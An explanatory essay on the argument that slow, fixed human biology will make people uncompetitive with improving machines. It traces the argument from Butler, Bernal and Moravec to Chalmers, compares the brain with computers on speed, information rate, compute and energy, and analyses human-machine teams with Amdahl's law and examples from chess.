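# Whether biological limits would make humans uncompetitive as computing advances, and whether that would be good or bad

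## The argument in steps, and who first made it

Evolution changes the human brain over many thousands of years, while engineers improve computers from one year to the next. Since the 1860s, writers have argued from this difference that if computers keep improving and brains do not, the biological part of any partnership between people and machines will eventually hold it back. On this argument, rivals that do without people will then overtake the partnership, and people will lose work, income and influence to machines. Some of these writers feared that outcome and others looked forward to it. Whether it will happen is a question for physics, economics and political theory, separate from the ethical question of whether it would be good.

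The central idea is that of a biological bottleneck, which is the biological part of a joint system when its speed, capacity or cost limits what the whole system can do. Suppose a computer takes nine hours to do a job and a person then takes one hour to check it. A computer ten thousand times as fast would cut the total from ten hours to one hour and about three seconds. An even faster computer could save only those three seconds. Finishing much sooner would require speeding up the person or doing without the check.

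### The premises

Few of the writers who use the argument spell it out. In full, it has five premises:

1. Computing keeps improving, while the human brain stays nearly fixed.
2. The slowest necessary part of a joint system limits the whole system.
3. Systems without the biological part therefore come to do better than joint systems, or to cost less.
4. Competition favours whoever uses the better or cheaper system.
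5. Whoever cannot compete loses resources, unless something protects them.

The conclusion is displacement: people lose work, income, influence or territory to machines, without anyone necessarily killing them.

The "therefore" in premise 3 depends on a further assumption, that machines can eventually do whatever a job still needs a person to do. As long as a job really needs a person, nobody can build a version without one, and people who can do that part of the job are scarce and probably well paid. This bottleneck gives engineers a reason to look for a way to replace the person, but it doesn't mean they will find one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the assumption openly in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that the world was "very near" the time when almost every essential human function, mental or physical, would have an artificial counterpart.

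Premise 4 applies to groups as much as individuals. A firm or a country can gain by automating even if most of its members would rather it didn't, because the gain comes at the expense of other firms and countries. Premise 5 has an exception, since property law, taxes and elections can protect people who no longer compete. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected the vote to be one of the few advantages people would keep. Readers who accept the first four premises could still expect opposite futures if they disagree about whether such protections will last.

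None of the five premises is about whether the outcome would be good or bad, so a verdict on displacement needs a further premise about value. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave a warning on this point at the start of *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), a short book that is one of the main sources of the argument. He wrote that there is a "future of desire" and a "future of fate", and that people have never learnt to tell them apart. Someone who cares most about the survival of culture may welcome machines that carry it on, while someone who cares most about the people now alive, or about human beings as such, can agree with every prediction and be appalled. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, quickly supplied a value premise that no fact about computers supports. People die anyway, he wrote, and live on only in their children and their culture,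 so shouldn't they rejoice to see the culture become as robust as possible?

### Three meanings of "uncompetitive"

"Uncompetitive" here means unable to earn or hold resources against rivals. The word can refer to three different situations, and readers can easily mistake an argument that establishes one for an argument about another.

- The task threshold: machines do every task better than people do. Moravec asked what he would do when a computer could write his article, and do his research, better than he could. Machines cross this threshold when every worker has to ask the same question about every part of the job.
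- The wage threshold: human work earns less than a person costs to keep. If a machine that costs two dollars a day to own and run translates as much as a human translator, and as well, no client has a reason to pay the translator more than two dollars a day for the same pages. In a rich country nobody can live on that.
- The resource threshold: humans lose their share of resources such as land, energy and capital. Moravec imagined solar-powered robot factories on the asteroids that build more robot factories. The number of people need not fall in his picture, but the machines multiply faster.

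Machines could cross the task threshold while wages stay well above the cost of living. The reason is comparative advantage, which means being relatively least bad at a task. It can make trade worthwhile even for a party that is worse at everything. For example, a machine might be able to write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. For each hour the machine cooks, its owner gives up 100 reports, or five per meal. The owner therefore gains by paying the person anything less than five reports a meal and keeping the machine writing. Near the top of that range, the person earns almost ten reports an hour, compared with the one they could write alone. This holds only while machine time is scarce. If the owner can add a second machine that cooks for less than the person charges, the person's pay has to fall to match.

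People could also keep their resources even if wages fell below the cost of living, because wages are only one source of income. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, pointed out that employers can replace workers with something more efficient, whereas owners keep their position until they choose to sell. He compared the owners of automated firms with feudal lords, whose income came from land that other people worked. People who own nothing would not have this kind of income, and Moravec went on to discuss a proposal by James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

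The resource threshold concerns people's share of resources, which can fall even as people get richer. Suppose people own 99 per cent of everything and machines control the remaining 1 per cent. If human holdings grow by 2 per cent a year and machine holdings by 5 per cent, the two are level after roughly 160 years. From then on people own the smaller share, though they are more than twenty times as rich as when they started. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the resources are for. A smaller share matters a lot if people and machines bid for the same land, or if wealth buys political power, but much less if people only want to live well and nobody interferes with them.

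### Displacement, replacement and succession

The five premises reach displacement and go no further. Two other outcomes often get mixed up with it.

Moravec described networked computers taking over the work of clerks, secretaries and managers. This is displacement, in which people lose their jobs but go on living.

Replacement is an outcome in which machine minds exist and biological humans no longer do. It doesn't have to involve violence. In Bernal's version, people gradually replace their organs, and finally their brain cells, with synthetic ones, until the original human line survives at most "as some curious relic". Displacement leads to replacement only if the people who lose out go unprotected and die off, or if everyone eventually chooses to change.

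Succession means that machines replace humans as the beings that direct the future, whether or not humans survive. The English writer Samuel Butler gave the oldest example, and one of the clearest, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, living on under kind masters and probably in more comfort than before. The argument from displacement to succession also needs the premise that whoever holds the resources makes the decisions, which is plausible but is a separate claim about politics.

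One of the three can also happen without another in less obvious ways. If every person moved into a machine body and remained the same person, biological humans would be gone, but it would be odd to say that anyone had taken over from them.

### From Butler to Chalmers

Less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler applied Darwin's way of thinking to machines. He compared the lever, the ancestor of all machinery, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machines with the slow progress of animals and plants. This contrast is the argument's first premise in nearly its modern form. Butler also held that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, so people breed their own successors by buying the better model.

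Butler also saw an obstacle: machines could not reproduce without human help. He thought the interests of people and machines would be inseparable until that changed, but he expected people to remove the obstacle themselves because they would benefit from doing so. He called the machines' eventual supremacy "simply a question of time", but gave no reason why better machinery should lead to anything like a mind. He also did not treat people and machines as a joint system. He described people as the machines' attendants and did not suggest that their slowness holds the machines back. The letter ends with a demand for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to tell how much of it Butler meant. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, and a later article in the same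 newspaper, held by the archive Papers Past, traces ideas in the novel to the letter.

The idea that human biology would become a bottleneck came from Bernal. He argued that evolution is so slow compared with the growth of human control over nature that we can treat the body as constant. Changing human heredity would help only slowly, and only within the limits of flesh and blood. People might have a long way to go before their physiology and psychology became "the limiting factor" in their development, but he was sure that this would happen eventually. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote. His alternative was a brain in a rigid cylinder, with an artificial blood supply and instruments and limbs wired to its nerves. Later the brains would link up with one another, and synthetic parts would replace living cells. Bernal thought that life in open space would speed up the process,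 because a being with no organic material needs neither warmth nor air.

To his credit, he also stated the obvious objection that sufficiently responsive machines outside an unaltered body might give people all the control they need. He conceded that the first surgically altered people might perform worse than healthy ones. He replied only that the limit must come eventually, and didn't explain why outside machines could not keep pushing it back. He also made a large assumption in passing, that consciousness would continue unbroken while synthetic cells replaced organic ones.

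Bernal raises competition late in his book, and it is between altered and unaltered people, with no independent machines involved. He feared that the world might not have room for both groups and that the altered might reduce the number of unaltered people in self-defence, though he also thought the altered might leave the Earth to them. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

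Moravec turned these pieces into an argument about competition. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), he predicted that technological evolution would outpace biological evolution, and his essay of the following year contains nearly every step of the argument. He argued that machines only as clever as people would have the advantage, because they cost less to make and maintain and their makers could fit them to the job. He compared the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, with the Viking programme, which landed machines on Mars for one billion. The comparison is only about cost, since the Viking landers could do far less than an astronaut, as he acknowledged.

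He then asked why people would not simply stop developing technology. If the United States stopped alone, he answered, it would soon lose to the Soviet Union's army or its trading partners' economies, and the ideals behind the decision would no longer matter. If the whole human race stopped, a plague or asteroid would eventually wipe it out. Elon University has preserved a blunter remark of his about turning technology back, "Most of us would starve." The argument about rivals, which is premise 4, is stronger than the one about asteroids and bears directly on the question. The asteroid argument supports having a capable civilisation, but people who kept good telescopes and rockets while limiting their machines might be capable enough.

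Moravec considered several ways people might keep up by improving themselves. He dismissed genetic engineering as a way of building robots out of protein, a material that fails outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure. He objected that a human brain in a manufactured body, roughly the first stage Bernal had proposed, would keep its "limited and fixed intelligence". He favoured uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, either by scanning the brain or by gradually replacing its parts. He imagined a surgeon replacing a living brain with simulations, a hundred or so neurons at a time. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* extends the point about fixed biology to human instincts, which took shape over 100,000 years of hunting and gathering and suit farm work poorly and office work even worse. The farming example also weakens the point, because people took up farming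 against their instincts and it fed far more of them.

*Mind Children* removed the obstacle Butler had noticed. It describes culture as a second line of inheritance, which people keep outside their genes in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on living people, but machines do more of its upkeep every year. Moravec wrote that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, the "genetic takeover" is complete and human DNA is "out of a job". The essays of the 1990s add the exception in premise 5. Moravec expected laws and taxes to support people on Earth in a long retirement, but he expected no such protection in open space, where whoever fails to keep up with the neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

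He assumed that intelligence would follow once the hardware was powerful enough. At first he supported this with an analogy to evolution, which took about 300 million years for each stage from the first neuron to the human brain. Technology seemed to take about thirty years per stage, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950, and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. That pace implied "truly smart machines" by 2010. By 1993 he had moved his forecast for robots with human-level reasoning to the 2030s. The wrong date doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the analogy was weak evidence for it.

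In 2010 the philosopher of mind David Chalmers discussed what places people might have in a world of far more capable machines. He wrote that if people are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, they will in the long run probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". The same sentence opens Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*. He was arguing against the hope that people could keep pace through a partial merger, by adding implants and software to their brains. On his view, any biological part that remained would still set the limit, however much equipment surrounded it. People could replace the brain's parts gradually, or have the brain scanned and the scan loaded into a computer, with further enhancement to follow in either case.

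The sentence is more cautious than anything in Moravec, since it begins with "if" and includes "probably". It assumes that machines will surpass the best an enhanced brain could do and doesn't mention competition, so it gives people who neither need nor want to match the machines no reason to give up their biological brains.

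## How the brain compares with computers in speed, capacity and energy

Chalmers's conclusion depends on how far, and in which respects, machines can surpass the brain. Computer components became faster than the brain's decades ago, but computers may still use more energy per operation. So the first premise, that computing keeps improving while the brain stays nearly fixed, needs testing separately on each measure. It also matters whether a lead on each measure helps anyone do useful work.

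Two surveys cover most of this subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the advantages of machine minds in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) and sorts them into hardware and software advantages. Kaj Sotala's article *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) also includes a category for human handicaps, such as biased reasoning, which Bostrom treats more briefly.

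### Advantages of hardware

By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, so the chip's parts are ten million times as fast. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, similarly contrast the brain's electrical pulses, which take milliseconds, with transistors that switch at several gigahertz.

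This speed gap is enormous, but it stopped growing in the mid-2000s, when clock rates levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. Since then, engineers have added compute (the stock of computing capacity, measured in operations per second) mostly by making chips do more things at once. The brain also works in parallel, with some 86 billion neurons, so it compares much better with computers on total operations per second than on the speed of each operation.

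Clock speed matters most when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A neuron firing at its top rate sends about 100 pulses in half a second, so anything a person does in that time can involve only about 100 steps in sequence, while a chip can perform about a billion.

Signals also travel slowly in the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, while light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If one part of a system must send a signal to another and receive a reply within ten milliseconds, the two can be about 60 centimetres apart when connected by nerves and about 1,000 kilometres apart when connected by optical fibre. Signals would therefore take longer to cross a larger brain, though evolution has partly offset this delay. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold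 in volume while their rhythms hardly changed, possibly because a few thick, fast fibres make up for the distance.

Memory is harder to compare because nobody knows how the brain stores information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by about 5 bits for the strength of each, and get roughly 50 terabytes. They regard this as a vast overestimate of what a brain holds. The genome could supply at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who memorised 10 bits every second without sleeping for 100 years would add less than 4 gigabytes. Together, these would fit on a thumb drive. Ma and Guo use simulations to estimate 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, about 150,000 times the 50 terabytes. These estimates differ too much to establish how far computers are ahead or behind. It is clearer that people can attend to very little at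 a time. *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2020 article, cites the psychologist George Miller's classic figure of about seven items, give or take two.

A server rarely lasts as long as a human career, but its owner can copy its contents to a new machine, which nobody can yet do with a brain.

### Advantages of software

That last advantage comes from being software, not from fast chips, and so do the abilities to be copied, edited, paused and merged. A country that needs 1,000 more surgeons has to train 1,000 people for a decade or longer. If a program could do the work, its makers would train it once and then pay only for the machines to run the other 999 copies. They could change one part of it, test the result and restore the old version if the change did harm. They could also stop it when there was no work and restart it a year later, and it would have forgotten nothing and had no living costs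 in between.

Sotala and Bostrom both also cite easier cooperation as an advantage. Copies of one program could share the same goals, and so avoid much of the bargaining and monitoring that groups of people need. But identical copies would also share their mistakes, so they could all make the same error at once, which a large group of surgeons, for example, would seldom do.

Merging is the least certain of these abilities. Programs can easily read the same records, but combining what two of them have learnt is harder. Averaging the connection strengths of two separately trained neural networks usually produces a network that performs far worse than either, although it can work if the two began as copies of one another.

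The software advantages probably matter more to the argument. They would exist even if chips never improved again, and faster neurons would not give them to people. An uploaded human mind would have them too, because they come from running on a computer rather than in a brain.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, while their senses take in about a billion. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million, as in the game Twenty Questions.

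Take a fast typist copying a handwritten page. At 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and five letters to a word, the typist strikes ten keys a second. It is tempting to count the keys on the keyboard and conclude that each stroke carries four or five bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, and each letter carries only about one bit of news. The typist therefore handles

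2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister test whether slow fingers explain the figure of 10 bits a second by considering people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded after looking at it for a few seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which is just under 12 bits a second with very little hand movement. Other tasks give similar figures: about 5 for memorising binary digits, 10 for professional play of the video game *StarCraft*, and 18 for memorising a pack of cards. Reading and speech are higher, at roughly 28 to 45, so "10 bits" means a range from about 5 to 50.

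One eye has six million cone cells, which detect colour. Each can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total input of 1.6 billion bits a second. This is about a hundred million times the rate at which a person's behaviour conveys information, a ratio that Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex transmits information about as fast as a person's behaviour does.

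Their most promising explanation is that people think about one thing at a time, while the senses work in parallel. Chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though a player who could follow hundreds of lines at once would have a huge advantage. Thought may have inherited this limit from the first nervous systems, which steered small animals towards food. An animal can only be in one place, so it needs to choose only one direction at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch would be much less puzzling if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second.

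The published objections mostly concern what Zheng and Meister left out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that they had ignored the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including these would give a far higher rate. He found their case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

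Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in the answer, estimated the missing part. If each of 14 major joint groups can take ten positions, and the positions are recorded ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. This repeats the mistake of counting the keys on the keyboard, because it treats every joint as independent and every position as unpredictable, whereas a walking person's next posture follows closely from the last one. The company concedes that many of the combinations are physically impossible. Even if 465 were right, sensory input would be about two million times greater.

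Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, asked people to follow a target by hand and estimated that they used more information per second to correct errors as the task got harder. A person's everyday rate may therefore partly reflect how much effort a task requires, though there could still be a ceiling. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated that the capacity for selecting what to attend to is even lower, at 3 to 4 bits a second.

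The figure of 10 bits a second holds up fairly well as a measure of deliberate choice, but it is a poor measure of how much work the brain does. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses the cube again to explain why. A solver makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and Zheng and Meister count only those decisions. They leave out the grip, balance, touch and dozens of small corrections that each turn also requires, because none of these changes which face turns. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so the brain might form plans faster than people can carry them out, though nobody has shown that it does.

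The rate also does not measure the value of a choice. A judge who finds a defendant guilty or not guilty after a month-long trial has produced at most one bit. A program that wrote English at 100 words a second would reach 500 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, even if the text were worthless.

Zheng and Meister's measurements don't support their claim that machines will clearly excel at any task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Speed alone doesn't give a machine the ability to do a task, and for a long time fast computers could not recognise a cat. The measurements do support a narrower claim, that people will lose to machines where both can do a job and the faster one wins. Organisers of *StarCraft* tournaments already slow the machines down to a human rate of play. Zheng and Meister expect that people will eventually stay away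 from road traffic designed for faster machine drivers, "just as snails should avoid the highways".

### How much computing the brain does

Many forecasts, starting with Moravec's, depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Researchers usually give it in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The brain does no arithmetic of this kind, so the estimate has to mean something like the number of operations per second that would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does.

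Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match the brain's. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 times and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses cross synapses every second. Simulating the effect of one pulse might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second (FLOP/s). Computing whether each of the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire adds the same range again, at 100 to a million operations a second per neuron.

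His second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Moravec had done this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that finding edges and motion takes a billion calculations a second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Neural networks that predict its output more closely need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

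The other two methods use the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound and the communication between its parts as evidence. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. *Artificial Stupidity* reports Bostrom's estimate of at most about 10^17.

Such ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter for thought. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, gives a separate estimate for each level of detail. Simulating neurons as simple units that send pulses would need around 10^18 FLOP/s, modelling the electrical behaviour of their branches around 10^22, and following every molecule around 10^43. Preserving a particular person may require more detail than performing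 the same tasks, and Carlsmith considers only the tasks.

Ma and Guo's recent estimate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is more than 6,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. They simulated idealised balls of up to 15,600 neurons and used the patterns they found to calculate the computing capacity of 86 billion neurons. They assumed that information lies in long repeating patterns of activity across whole groups of cells. If brains don't use most of the patterns available to them, the true figure could be far lower, so the estimate is weak evidence against Carlsmith's range.

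Even a perfect estimate would not be enough to predict when machines will be able to do what people do. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, some 400 times Carlsmith's best guess, but no program existed that could make it do a lawyer's or a plumber's job. A computer also needs enough memory, fast access to it, and the right software. Carlsmith points out that training that software takes far more compute than running it once.

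His estimate could also be higher than machines need. He compares the brain to an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks, which shows an engineer that 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but not that a better design would need as many. Evolution could never scrap the brain and start again, so machines may be able to match it with much less computing power. Moravec used the hardware figure almost as a forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. It is more useful for judging roughly whether computers have enough raw capacity, and by most of these estimates the largest ones have had enough for years.

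### The objection from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many incandescent light bulbs. If computers need far more energy to do the same work, they may never displace people on a large scale.

Comparing the brain's energy efficiency with a chip's depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work that went on sale in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. On this basis the chip uses 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation and the brain 2 × 10^-14, so the brain is 35 times as efficient. Newer chips are more efficient than the H100. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 operations a second, it is 3,500 times as efficient as the H100, but if it does only 10^13, the H100 is more efficient.

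Physics also limits how efficient brains and computers could become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a brain using 20 watts could therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second, or 78 billion for every neuron. No neuron does anywhere near that many separate things a second, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. However, an operation on two numbers erases many bits, and working parts have to move signals and keep errors rare, so no practical machine gets close to the minimum.

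In *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell used this last point to argue that most of the apparent room for improvement does not exist. He claimed that a reliable bit requires many times Landauer's minimum energy, that any large computer uses most of its energy to send signals along its wires, and that a synapse does a more complicated job than flipping a bit. He concluded that the brain is close to the practical limit for a computer of its kind at its temperature. If he is right, engineers can match the brain's efficiency but not greatly exceed it.

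His critics mainly objected that he had treated the energy losses in one type of wiring as physically unavoidable, when cables and optical fibres carry signals over long distances using much less energy. Another difficulty, which Carlsmith's bridge illustrates, is that a brain could use the least possible energy on every operation and still perform far more operations than the job needs.

Ma and Guo go further than Cannell and put the brain at 79 per cent of the maximum efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. Their figure depends on their very high estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate were replaced with Carlsmith's best guess and everything else stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

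Even if the brain is far more efficient than a chip, its 20-watt power use will not decide whether people stay competitive, because firms choose what costs less money and energy is a small part of the cost. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, running a 0.7-kilowatt chip costs $0.07 an hour. If the chip itself cost $30,000 and ran constantly for four years, that would add about 86 cents an hour. Food is a more expensive source of energy than electricity. A daily diet of 2,000 kilocalories contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so someone who eats for $5 a day pays roughly twenty times as much per kilowatt-hour as the chip's owner does. The chip uses more energy, but its electricity costs only about $1.70 a day, a third of the food bill. How these costs compare with wages is a question for economics.

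If matching a person took 10^17 FLOP/s, the job would need 100 H100s and cost about $93 an hour, nearly all of it for hardware. Running one H100 for each of the world's eight billion people would take 5.6 million megawatts, about one and a half times the electricity the world now generates. Energy could therefore slow the spread of machines and make power stations worth fighting over, but the power needed to run one chip gives a worker competing with it very little protection.

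### Living neurons and better brains

Because neurons use so little energy, engineers might build computers out of them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported growing about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a chip and connecting them to a simple version of the video game Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and a random one when they missed. Their rallies grew longer within five minutes. In 2025 the company began selling the CL1, a unit that costs about $35,000 and keeps such cells alive for up to six months.

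Devices like this are still research instruments, far from competing with ordinary chips. The Pong culture had about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a brain, and whatever a culture learns is lost when it dies. Larger cultures, including organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells), would still signal as slowly as the brain and would lack the main benefits of software. Even if they succeeded, they would do little for people, because a firm that could rent cultured neurons would need employees no more than a firm that rents chips.

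The other possibility is to improve biological brains. Parents who use IVF can choose among embryos by their genes. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average compared with choosing at random, given the genetic knowledge of the time. Better knowledge would increase that gain, and repeating the selection over several generations would increase it much further. But each generation takes about 24 years. If computing power kept doubling every two years, the rate Zheng and Meister give, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

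Drugs act immediately but have less effect. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers common stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items a knapsack could carry. On the drugs, people spent more time and tried more moves than on the placebo, but packed less valuable knapsacks.

Neither method would make neurons faster, and there are reasons to think their speed would be hard to change. Jiang suggests, following the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, that muscles help set the brain's pace, because the proteins that make them contract are much the same in all mammals and the brain's commands have to reach them in time. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit on conscious thought. Still, the best mathematicians have neurons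 about as fast as everyone else's and brains that run on about the same 20 watts, so people could become considerably better at their work without raising the speed limit. For a few decades, that might matter a good deal to people competing with one another.

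## Whether people and machines combined would be held back by the human part

Someone who thinks better but no faster can still keep everyone else waiting for an answer. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made a similar point in 1967, when other engineers hoped to build faster computers by running many processors side by side. He argued that almost every program contains steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and that extra processors cannot speed those up. The formula now named after him applies equally well to people working with machines. It shows how much the slowest necessary part limits the whole (the argument's second premise) and how far ahead a rival without that part would be (the third).

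### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that goes on steps machines can speed up. People keep the remaining steps, which last 1 − p. If machines do their share s times as fast, it lasts p/s, while the human share lasts as long as before. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If people keep 10 per cent of the work and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times as fast. The human part then takes 92 per cent of the total time. The job would go 100 times as fast if machines did all of it, but while people keep their tenth, it can never go more than 10 times as fast, however good the machines become.

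| Speed of the machines (s) | Speedup with the human step | Speedup without it | Lead of the rival without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 100.9 times |

Increasing machine speed from 100 to 1,000 times the old speed hardly helps the team, but it makes the rival's lead more than nine times as large. A firm that keeps its people therefore gains most by shortening the human step. With machines at 100 times the old speed, halving that step would raise the team's speedup from 9.2 to 17.

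All this assumes that the job needs the human step, that the step must come before or after the machines' work, and that it cannot be made shorter. But a firm usually has many jobs in progress. One person can check the first while machines do the second, and the firm can hire more people to check. Each job still waits for its check, but the firm's total output depends on how many checkers it can afford.

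The human step may also stay the same size while the machines' work grows. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, observed that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger problem. In a team that works for an hour, a person might spend six minutes deciding what to do, and machines might spend the other 54 minutes working 100 times as fast as before. The team would do 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours' worth of the old work, while machines alone would do 100, so including the person reduces output by about a tenth. In Amdahl's version, where the job is fixed, the same person reduces the team's speed by nine-tenths.

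Gustafson's calculation supports a common reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that a slow part can set goals for a fast one using very few bits. Choosing one of a thousand bridge designs takes ten bits, or about a second of decisions at the brain's rate. This works well when people already know what they want and still want it when the machines finish, but less well when someone has to study all thousand designs to find the best one, because the human step then grows with the machines' output. Sometimes there is no time to choose. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds, so some naval guns can fire without an order. The officer decides earlier, by switching the gun to automatic.

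Losing a tenth of output may not matter much in one year, but the loss can compound. If a firm without people grows by 10 per cent a year and an equally large firm with people grows by 9 per cent, the firm with people will be half the size of the other after about 76 years. That assumes both reinvest everything they earn and that the people's choices bring no benefit.

### Chess teams, from 1998 to the end of their lead

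Chess has the longest record of people partnering with improving machines. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

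In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Grandmasters with computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone, but the winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in directing the programs. Teams of people and computers still won more games than chess programs playing alone in a 2014 freestyle event, by 53 to 42, the writer Kevin Kelly reports in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014).

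Teams of people and engines did not keep their lead over engines alone for much longer. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an unaided engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. In correspondence chess, players may still use engines and can spend days on a move, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. These results suggest that people have almost nothing left to add to the engines' play. They don't show that people make the engines worse, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway.

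A human partner can stop being useful as an engine improves, even if the human stays just as good. Suppose an engine chooses badly in 10 per cent of difficult positions, and its human partner spots half of the bad moves but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the good ones. In 1,000 positions, the partner corrects 50 bad moves and spoils 9 good ones. When the engine improves until it errs in only 1 per cent of positions, the same partner corrects 5 and spoils about 10. The human can therefore hold the team back through mistakes as well as slowness.

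Teams of people and computers kept their lead over computers playing alone for more than fifteen years after a computer had beaten the best human chess player. This is some evidence that people can stay useful for a while after machines overtake them, but chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and few jobs have either. Chess between people is also thriving, although a phone can beat the world champion. Spectators want to watch human players, and organisers expel anyone who secretly uses a chess engine.

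### Experiments on people working with AI

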